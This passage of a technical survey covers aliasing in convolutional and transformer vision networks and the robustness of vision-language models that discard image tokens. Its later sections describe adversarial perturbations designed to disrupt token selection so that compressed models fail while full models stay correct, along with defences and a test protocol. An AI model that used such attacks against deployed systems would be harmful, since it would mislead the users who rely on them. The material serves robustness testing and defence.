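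On ImageNet, with changes of at most 1/255, no network kept more than 1.4% accuracy under APGD. ResNet-50 scored 0.07% with ordinary downsampling, 0.53% with FLC pooling and 0.67% with ASAP. Under FGSM, a weaker single-step attack, the same networks scored 36.0%, 59.1% and 57.7%. Replacing the downsampling layers thus raised accuracy by more than 20 points under FGSM but by less than one point under APGD.

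Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose more convincingly, from 40.8% to 50.8% for ResNet-50 with ASAP. Some of that gain may come from differences in training, because Grabinski and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained versions of the ordinary networks but trained each of the others themselves, once, following the original designers' procedures. In MobileNetV2, ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images by only one point and lowered it on clean images by 4.5 points.

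### Effect on single-step adversarial training

The best evidence that removing aliasing helps against attacks comes from work on catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in robustness that can occur during single-step adversarial training. Grabinski and colleagues changed the downsampling and trained each network three times on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives the mean accuracy under PGD and the standard deviation between runs.

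| Network | Ordinary | FLC | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.1% ± 14.9 | 32.2% ± 0.7 | 32.7% ± 0.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 23.4% ± 16.4 | 29.7% ± 11.8 | 37.6% ± 0.2 |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 32.5% ± 0.4 | 33.2% ± 0.2 | 33.2% ± 0.1 |

The large standard deviations may mean that some runs collapsed. For the ordinary ResNet-18, two runs near 32% and one near zero would give about 21.1 ± 14.9. If so, its successful runs were as robust as those with FLC pooling, and the repair helped by preventing a collapse. The Preact-ResNet-18 results are consistent with this explanation, because its ordinary version apparently never collapsed and the repairs added less than one point. FLC pooling was not completely reliable either, since a deviation of 11.8 in the wide ResNet suggests that at least one run lost much of its robustness.

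This result is stronger evidence than the rise in aliasing during a collapse, because the downsampling method was what differed between the networks. But the experiment has no control that filters without a stride, so the benefit may come from removing fine patterns rather than from preventing aliasing.

The extra Fourier transforms roughly double the training time. Grabinski and colleagues compare this with stronger forms of adversarial training, which take 8 to 16 times as long.

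### Filtering the activation functions as well

A network that removes aliasing only at its strides still has aliasing from its activation functions. The usual remedy is to enlarge the feature map by a factor of two, apply the activation function, remove the frequencies that the original grid can't hold, and return to that grid. This doesn't make a ReLU perfectly stable, because it creates arbitrarily high frequencies and even the enlarged grid can't hold them all.

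Polynomial activations create only a limited range of frequencies. If a cosine with a period of 16 pixels is sampled at every second pixel, the eight samples add up to 2.41 after a ReLU, or to 2.61 if the cosine moves by one pixel. If the samples are squared instead, they add up to 4 in both positions. The sum can still change when the samples are cubed, although Chaman and Dokmanić state that it is equally stable for every whole-number power. A cosine with a period of six pixels has the samples 1, −0.5, −0.5 after subsampling, or 0.5, 0.5, −1 if it is first shifted by one pixel. The cubes add up to 0.75 without the shift and −0.75 with it, because cubing creates a wave with three times the frequency, which aliases to a constant at this sampling rate. Upsampling the feature map before cubing allows it to represent the higher frequency without aliasing.

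AFC, the alias-free convolutional network from 2023, combines enlarged maps with polynomial activations, which in theory makes it exactly stable even under cyclic shifts by fractions of a pixel. Michaeli and Soudry carried the approach over to transformers with XCiT. They write the kind of attention that keeps a network equivariant as

$$\text{output} = Q\, f(K^\top V),$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are linear functions of the tokens and $f$ can be any function. Each entry of $K^\top V$ is a sum over all positions, $\sum_n K_{ni} V_{nj}$. A shift moves both factors together and leaves the sum unchanged, so only $Q$ moves, and the output moves with it. They also filtered the activations and the strides in the patch embedding, left out the position-dependent vectors, and normalized the tokens with one variance per layer instead of one per token.

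Polynomial activations worked less well here than in AFC. They lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the small XCiT-Nano from 70.4% to 65.8%, so the final design uses filtering with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The table compares this design with an adaptive grid in the patch embedding. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly at all 169 shifts in a 13×13 grid with half-pixel steps.

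| XCiT-Nano | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| Adaptive grid | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.5% |

The two repairs differ in how they handle half-pixel shifts. A whole-pixel shift moves existing values from one grid to another, so the adaptive layer can select them again. A half-pixel shift produces new values between the old ones, and none of the grids contains the old values. The alias-free model handles both kinds of shift because its feature maps describe nearly the same continuous picture wherever the samples fall. Even the 62.9% figure overstates the adaptive layer's robustness, because shifts that differ by whole pixels are equivalent for that layer and the 169 shifts therefore amount to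 only four different tests.

All of these shifts were cyclic and used ideal interpolation. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests with crop shifts and bilinear shifts, the alias-free XCiT-Small also had the highest worst-case accuracy of six transformers, ahead of the ordinary and adaptive versions. Among convolutional networks, AFC similarly had low change rates in Shifman and Weiss's crop tests.

The main drawback is the added computation. On eight graphics processors, the ordinary XCiT-Small took 69 hours to train, the version with the adaptive grid took 98, and the alias-free version took 487, mostly because of the Fourier transforms. Accuracy doesn't necessarily improve. After pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the alias-free model was 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but when both were trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch, it was 1.9 points less accurate.

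### One remaining source of aliasing

*UNet-AF* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2026) measures how much each component contributes to equivariance. A U-Net shrinks an image in several steps and enlarges it again to produce another image, in this case a sharpened version of a blurred photograph. The equivariance score compares the output for a shifted image with the shifted output for the original image, and expresses the difference in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase means the squared error is a tenth as large.

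They repaired the components one after another. Changing the normalization, padding, activations and upsampling raised the score only from 38 to 46 dB. Replacing max pooling with an ideal blur and subsampling then raised it to 82 dB. This might suggest that pooling had caused nearly all the error, so they checked by starting from the fully repaired network and putting back one ordinary component at a time.

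| Component put back | Equivariance | Quality of the sharpened image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 dB | 32.22 dB |
| Max pooling | 46.3 dB | 32.24 dB |
| Maximum, blur, subsample | 47.0 dB | 32.32 dB |
| Average pooling | 46.6 dB | 32.15 dB |
| Unfiltered GELU | 47.0 dB | 32.28 dB |
| Unfiltered upsampling | 45.9 dB | 32.15 dB |
| Ordinary layer normalization | 54.2 dB | 32.31 dB |
| Zero padding | 40.4 dB | 32.14 dB |

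Any one of these components undid most of the improvement. If the squared errors from different layers roughly add up, the largest remaining source dominates the total, and whichever repair comes last will look decisive. This affects how to interpret the causal tests in the previous section. If repairing a single downsampling layer in an ordinary network barely changes brittleness, that layer may still be an important source whose effect is masked by the others.

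Image quality hardly varied between the versions, so a large gain in equivariance does not necessarily improve the output. The finished network processed 290 images per second, compared with 2,114 for the original network. A faster variant processed 552 images per second but scored only 49 dB. For crop shifts the gain was small, from 42.8 to 46.6 dB, because no internal filter can restore pixels that have left the frame.

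### Which repair to try

If whole-pixel shifts change a classifier's answer, training with random crops is the first remedy to try, since crops add little computation and produce much of the stability on images similar to the training data. If instability remains, the downsampling layers can be replaced. An adaptive grid with a slight blur did best in the CIFAR-10 crop tests for ResNet-18, but BlurPool alone came within about a point of it and is easier to add to an existing design. The adaptive grid is more clearly worth its extra time when the test images differ from the training images and the border has little effect, as with objects on a plain background.

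An adaptive grid isn't enough for movements smaller than a pixel, as in video from a slowly moving camera. An alias-free network is the better choice if training can take roughly seven times as long. The same applies to models that output images, but one has to fix every component, including the padding. If a vision transformer is too expensive to retrain, one can instead average its outputs over four positions of the patch grid, though the gains Ercan measured were small.

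A blur, average pooling or one of the Fourier methods is the appropriate replacement for handling noise and other image damage. ASAP was more accurate than FLC pooling on corrupted images in all nine comparisons, but by at most 0.6 points. It makes sense to try BlurPool first and to keep a Fourier method only if it outperforms BlurPool after the same training.

None of these layers alone defends a model against adversarial perturbations. A model that must resist them needs adversarial training, preferably with multi-step attacks. If compute allows only single-step training, it is reasonable to add ASAP and test regularly with PGD to detect a collapse in robustness.

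When downsampling discards evidence a model needs, a different kind of change is required, because a blur removes even more fine detail and an adaptive grid still drops three quarters of the positions. The options are smaller patches, more channels at the stride, i-RevNet's rearrangement of positions into channels, or moving the stride from a 1×1 to a 3×3 convolution, as ResNet-B does. Moving the stride adds very little computation, but its effect on brittleness would have to be tested.

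## Testing vision-language models that drop image tokens

Replacing a strided layer usually means retraining the network, so comparing the two versions also compares two sets of weights. Vision-language models allow a cleaner test, because many systems speed them up by discarding most of an image's tokens, and several ways of doing this need no retraining. Researchers can therefore run the same weights on the same image with and without the discarded tokens, and see which errors occur only when the tokens are missing.

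### From an image to a short list of tokens

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, to turn an image into tokens. A small network converts these tokens into the format of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes image and text tokens as one sequence. LLaVA-1.5, an open model common in this research, splits each 336×336-pixel image into 14×14-pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens.

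Image tokens often make up about 80% of the input, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and a long video can produce more than 18,000 of them. Dropping most image tokens sharply reduces the number of comparisons in self-attention. With 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, a layer makes 640² = 409,600 comparisons. With 64 image tokens and the same text, it makes 128² = 16,384, or 4% as many.

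Most compression methods give each image token a score and keep the $K$ tokens with the highest scores. The score is often the attention that the token receives from the text. If $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from text token $i$ to image token $j$, and $R$ is the set of text tokens consulted, then

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} a_{ij}.$$

FastV uses only the last text token to choose which image tokens to drop after the language model's second layer. VisionZip ranks image tokens by attention inside the vision encoder, before the language model receives them. It keeps the highest-ranked tokens and merges the rest into a few averages. With a budget of 64 tokens, it keeps 54 and merges the others into 10. Other methods favour tokens that differ from one another, to cover more of the image.

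Token selection, like max pooling but unlike average pooling, discards different information depending on the input. The output of max pooling can't change by more than the largest change to any value in the window, but token selection has no such limit. Suppose a method keeps the two highest-scoring of three tokens, whose scores are 0.40, 0.21 and 0.20. Raising the last score by 0.02 replaces the second token with the third, and the two may describe unrelated parts of the picture.

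Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, measured how stable LLaVA's token rankings are when an image is shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically or in both directions. Only 20% of the 32 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 32 for the original image and all three shifts. With a budget of 192 tokens, the share was 44%. The patch-grid instability of vision transformers therefore also affects which tokens survive.

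### What the comparison can establish

The weights, the training data and the number of pixels are the same in both runs, so these rival causes of brittleness can't by themselves explain a difference between them. Li and colleagues use this to define a compression-specific failure. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model answers correctly about image $x$ with all tokens, and $c_K(x)$ be 1 if it does so with $K$ tokens. An altered image $x'$ causes a compression-specific failure if

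$$c(x) = c_K(x) = 1, \qquad c(x') = 1, \qquad c_K(x') = 0.$$

The definition leaves out questions that compression spoils even for the original image, and alterations that fool the full model too.

If a model fails only when its image tokens are compressed, the dropped tokens may have contained evidence it needed, but other effects of compression could also explain the failure. Compression shortens the sequence, and merging tokens creates averages that the language model may not have been trained on. To isolate the loss of evidence, an experiment has to change which tokens are kept and hold everything else fixed.

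### Errors on ordinary images

Li and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. POPE has questions about whether an object is in the picture, MME has yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning, and TextVQA has questions about text in photographs. The table gives accuracy with all image tokens and with a VisionZip budget of 64 tokens. The last two columns are for images under an attack described in the section on attacks below.

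| Model and benchmark | Original, all tokens | Original, 64 tokens | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | 84.6% | 79.6% | 82.6% | 64.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MME | 79.2% | 73.5% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 60.3% | 49.5% | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 86.3% | 84.1% | 81.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, MME | 90.0% | 88.6% | 81.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, TextVQA | 88.6% | 41.1% | 75.7% | 20.5% |
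| InternVL3.5, POPE | 82.2% | 80.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| InternVL3.5, MME | 88.6% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 75.7% |
| InternVL3.5, TextVQA | 71.5% | 48.6% | 65.9% | 32.3% |

On the original images, compression lowers scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points on POPE and MME but by 10.8 to 47.5 on TextVQA. This is probably because reading a sign depends on the few patches that contain its letters, whereas many patches can show that a dog is present. The 64-token budget is also more restrictive for some models than for others. It is a quarter of InternVL's 256 tokens and a ninth of LLaVA's 576, while Qwen3-VL's token count varies with the image.

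The method of selecting tokens also matters. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 averages 64.8 across nine benchmarks with all its image tokens. With 64 tokens, the average falls to 45.9 under FastV but only to 62.3 under CDPruner, which is designed to keep tokens that are varied and relevant to the question.

Two methods of selecting image tokens can be about equally accurate and still keep different evidence. Song and colleagues compared a method based on attention with one based on diversity, using GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes. Each method kept 64 tokens, and they had about 20 in common, compared with 7 expected by chance. Their accuracies were 55.6% and 58.7%, respectively. In a further test with the researchers' own versions of the two methods, only one was right on 13.4% of the questions. When they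 ran the attention method twice, changing only the altered images used to estimate how stable the attention was, only one run was right on 2.4%. Many of a compressed model's errors therefore come from the choice of tokens, since another set of the same size would have given the right answer.

### Random noise and the choice of tokens

To find out how noise affects which image tokens FastV keeps, Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to POPE images and ran LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL with and without FastV compression. Noise lowered accuracy more with compression, and the difference grew as FastV kept fewer tokens. They then repeated the test on the noisy images but made FastV keep the tokens it had chosen for the clean ones. Accuracy rose almost to its level on clean images.

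This control is the best causal evidence in the work on token dropping. The tokens were still noisy and FastV still dropped as many, but the models stayed fairly stable when the set of dropped tokens was fixed. Most of the damage must therefore have come from changes in which tokens FastV kept. Strided layers show a similar pattern, since a network with an adaptive grid discards as much as an ordinary one but withstands whole-pixel shifts.

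The effect is small for random noise, though. In a larger comparison, each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, and the compressed models kept 20% of their image tokens. On POPE, noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 97.8% to 95.5% with all tokens and from 88.4% to 79.1% with FastV. On TextVQA, noise lowered its accuracy by 13.4 points with all tokens and 11.0 with FastV. FastV made the loss larger in six of the nine pairings of model and benchmark. The share of clean accuracy retained under noise averaged 2.4 percentage points lower with compression than without it.

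### Attacks on the selection

An attacker can search for a perturbation that disturbs the token selection but leaves the full model's answers mostly intact. Zhang and colleagues built such an attack using the model's weights and compression settings, again with changes of up to 32/255. The table shows accuracy with all tokens and with the 20% that FastV keeps.

| Model and benchmark | Original, all tokens | Attacked, all tokens | Original, FastV | Attacked, FastV |
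|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8% | 92.0% | 88.4% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA, MME | 87.1% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2% | 73.5% | 74.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5% | 87.5% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MME | 90.9% | 84.9% | 74.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4% | 85.9% | 66.6% | 19.2% |

Across all tests, the share of clean accuracy retained was 47.6 points lower with compression, compared with 2.4 points for random noise. An engineer who tested only the full model would miss nearly all of this drop.

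Missing evidence alone can't easily explain a figure as low as 6.1%, because POPE asks yes-or-no questions and a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Perhaps the surviving tokens misled the model, or perhaps it answers "no" whenever it can't find the object and the correct answer to most of these questions was "yes".

The size of the perturbation also matters. When Li and colleagues repeated this attack on LLaVA with a limit of 4/255, it caused compression-specific failures in only 3.2% of eligible cases on average, though the rate was still 41.6% for Qwen3-VL on TextVQA under FastV. Li and colleagues' own attack needs access only to the vision encoder and uses the same altered image against every compression method and token budget. With the same limit of 4/255, it caused compression-specific failures in 20.4% of eligible cases on LLaVA, while the full model failed on 6.9%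 of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The compression-specific failure rate rose from 12.0% with 192 tokens to 28.8% with 32. In the earlier table of three models, their attack lowers accuracy more with 64 tokens than with all tokens in eight of nine rows, all except InternVL on POPE.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tokens causes such failures. They took attacked images on which only the compressed LLaVA failed, left each image's encoding fixed, and exchanged 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept (4 of 54 at a budget of 64) for tokens it had merged away. Random exchanges corrected 17.4% of the failures, and exchanges chosen for their support of the correct answer corrected 42.0%. Changing a few tokens can therefore change the answer. But because the second method used the correct answer to choose tokens, it may have favoured ones that push the model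 towards a particular word, whether or not they contain real evidence, a weakness that the control with the clean ranking doesn't have. One could test for this effect by choosing tokens that support a wrong answer and counting how many correct answers they overturn.

A shorter sequence doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) filled all 576 positions with copies of the surviving tokens, so the language model always received a sequence of the same length. They used only questions that LLaVA answered correctly with the picture and wrongly with a black image. Their attack, limited to 2/255, lowered average accuracy from 93.2% to 89.7% with all tokens, a loss of 3.5 points. The loss was 9.3 points with 64 distinct tokens and 15.6 with 16. Several of the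 researchers also worked on *Still There, No Longer Seen*, so the two results are not independent.

### When dropping tokens helps

Compression can also remove the tokens that make an attack succeed. Zhang and colleagues ran conventional attacks, which target the full model, and then applied FastV to the attacked images. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MME fell to 20.5% with all tokens but only to 32.7% with FastV, even though FastV had lowered its accuracy on the original images. In eight of nine pairings of model and benchmark, the model kept a larger share of its clean accuracy with FastV than without it.

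Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case most directly in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They argue that some image tokens lie far from anything the language model learned from text and therefore have unpredictable effects. They report that pruning these tokens reduces hallucinations and makes the model harder to jailbreak (trick into producing content it should refuse). This is compatible with the failures above because their method chooses tokens by a different rule and they measure different outcomes. For example, a model can answer fewer questions correctly and still refuse more harmful requests.

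There is less evidence on everyday image damage. *HAP* (2026), which presents a pruning method for Qwen2.5-VL, reports a loss of about 3% under image corruptions and multi-turn conversations, so a compressed model isn't necessarily fragile in ordinary use. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) reports that selecting tokens by clustering beats other pruning methods under moderate to heavy noise, but this ranking doesn't show whether pruning itself helps. *Efficient Vision-Language Reasoning via Adaptive Token Pruning* (2025) suggests that pruning removes noisy background patches, but describes its results as preliminary.

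The rate of compression-specific failures can't show whether compression makes a model less accurate on altered images, because it includes only the correct answers that compression turns wrong. A fair test also has to count the wrong answers that compression corrects. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers about altered images, compression turns 60 correct answers wrong and corrects 80 that the full model gets wrong. The failure rate is 6%, but the compressed model gets 20 more answers right than the full model.

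### Defences and their cost

Masking parts of the image is a poor defence. Zhang and colleagues masked the regions that LLaVA ranked highest, which raised the compressed model's accuracy under attack from 33.7% to 66.9% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%. Masking random regions lowered accuracy on clean images by only two percentage points, but raised accuracy under attack to just 40.4%. A detector based on changes in the full model's answers did about as well as guessing, because the attack leaves those answers mostly unchanged.

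Stabilizing the ranking works better. Li and colleagues rank the tokens at four positions of the patch grid, the same four that Ercan averaged over for segmentation, and keep the tokens with the best average rank. This requires the encoder to process four images but adds no computation to the language model. For LLaVA with VisionZip, it reduced compression-specific failures from 18.2% to 3.4%, and average accuracy on original images changed by at most about half a point. Most of the protection disappeared when the attack was designed with knowledge of the defence. The failure rate rose to 12.7%, compared with 17.0% for the same attack without the defence.

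Song and colleagues also favour stable tokens. They measure each token's attention on several slightly altered copies of the image and compute $u$, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The token's score is its attention on the original image multiplied by $1/(1+u)$, so a token with $u = 0.5$ keeps two thirds of its score. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing the unstable ones reduced accuracy less than removing the stable ones. Their full method, which also selects for diversity, averaged 63.2 with 64 tokens, compared with 62.3 for CDPruner. These scores are for unaltered images and don't measure resistance to attacks.

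### A test protocol

1. Run the original images with all tokens and with every token budget that the deployed system may use. Report each task separately, and include one that requires reading text.
2. Keep the questions that the model answers correctly in both conditions but gets wrong when a black image replaces the picture.
3. Alter the images with one-pixel shifts, with noise of several strengths, and with attacks on both the full model and the selection. Run each altered image in both conditions, and count the answers that are wrong only with compression and those that are wrong only without it.
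4. For each failure that occurs only with compression, rerun the altered image with the tokens selected for the original image, and again with equally many random tokens. If the original selection restores the answer clearly more often than a random one, the change in selection is the likely cause.
5. Test any defence against an attack designed with knowledge of it, and report its effect on the original images.
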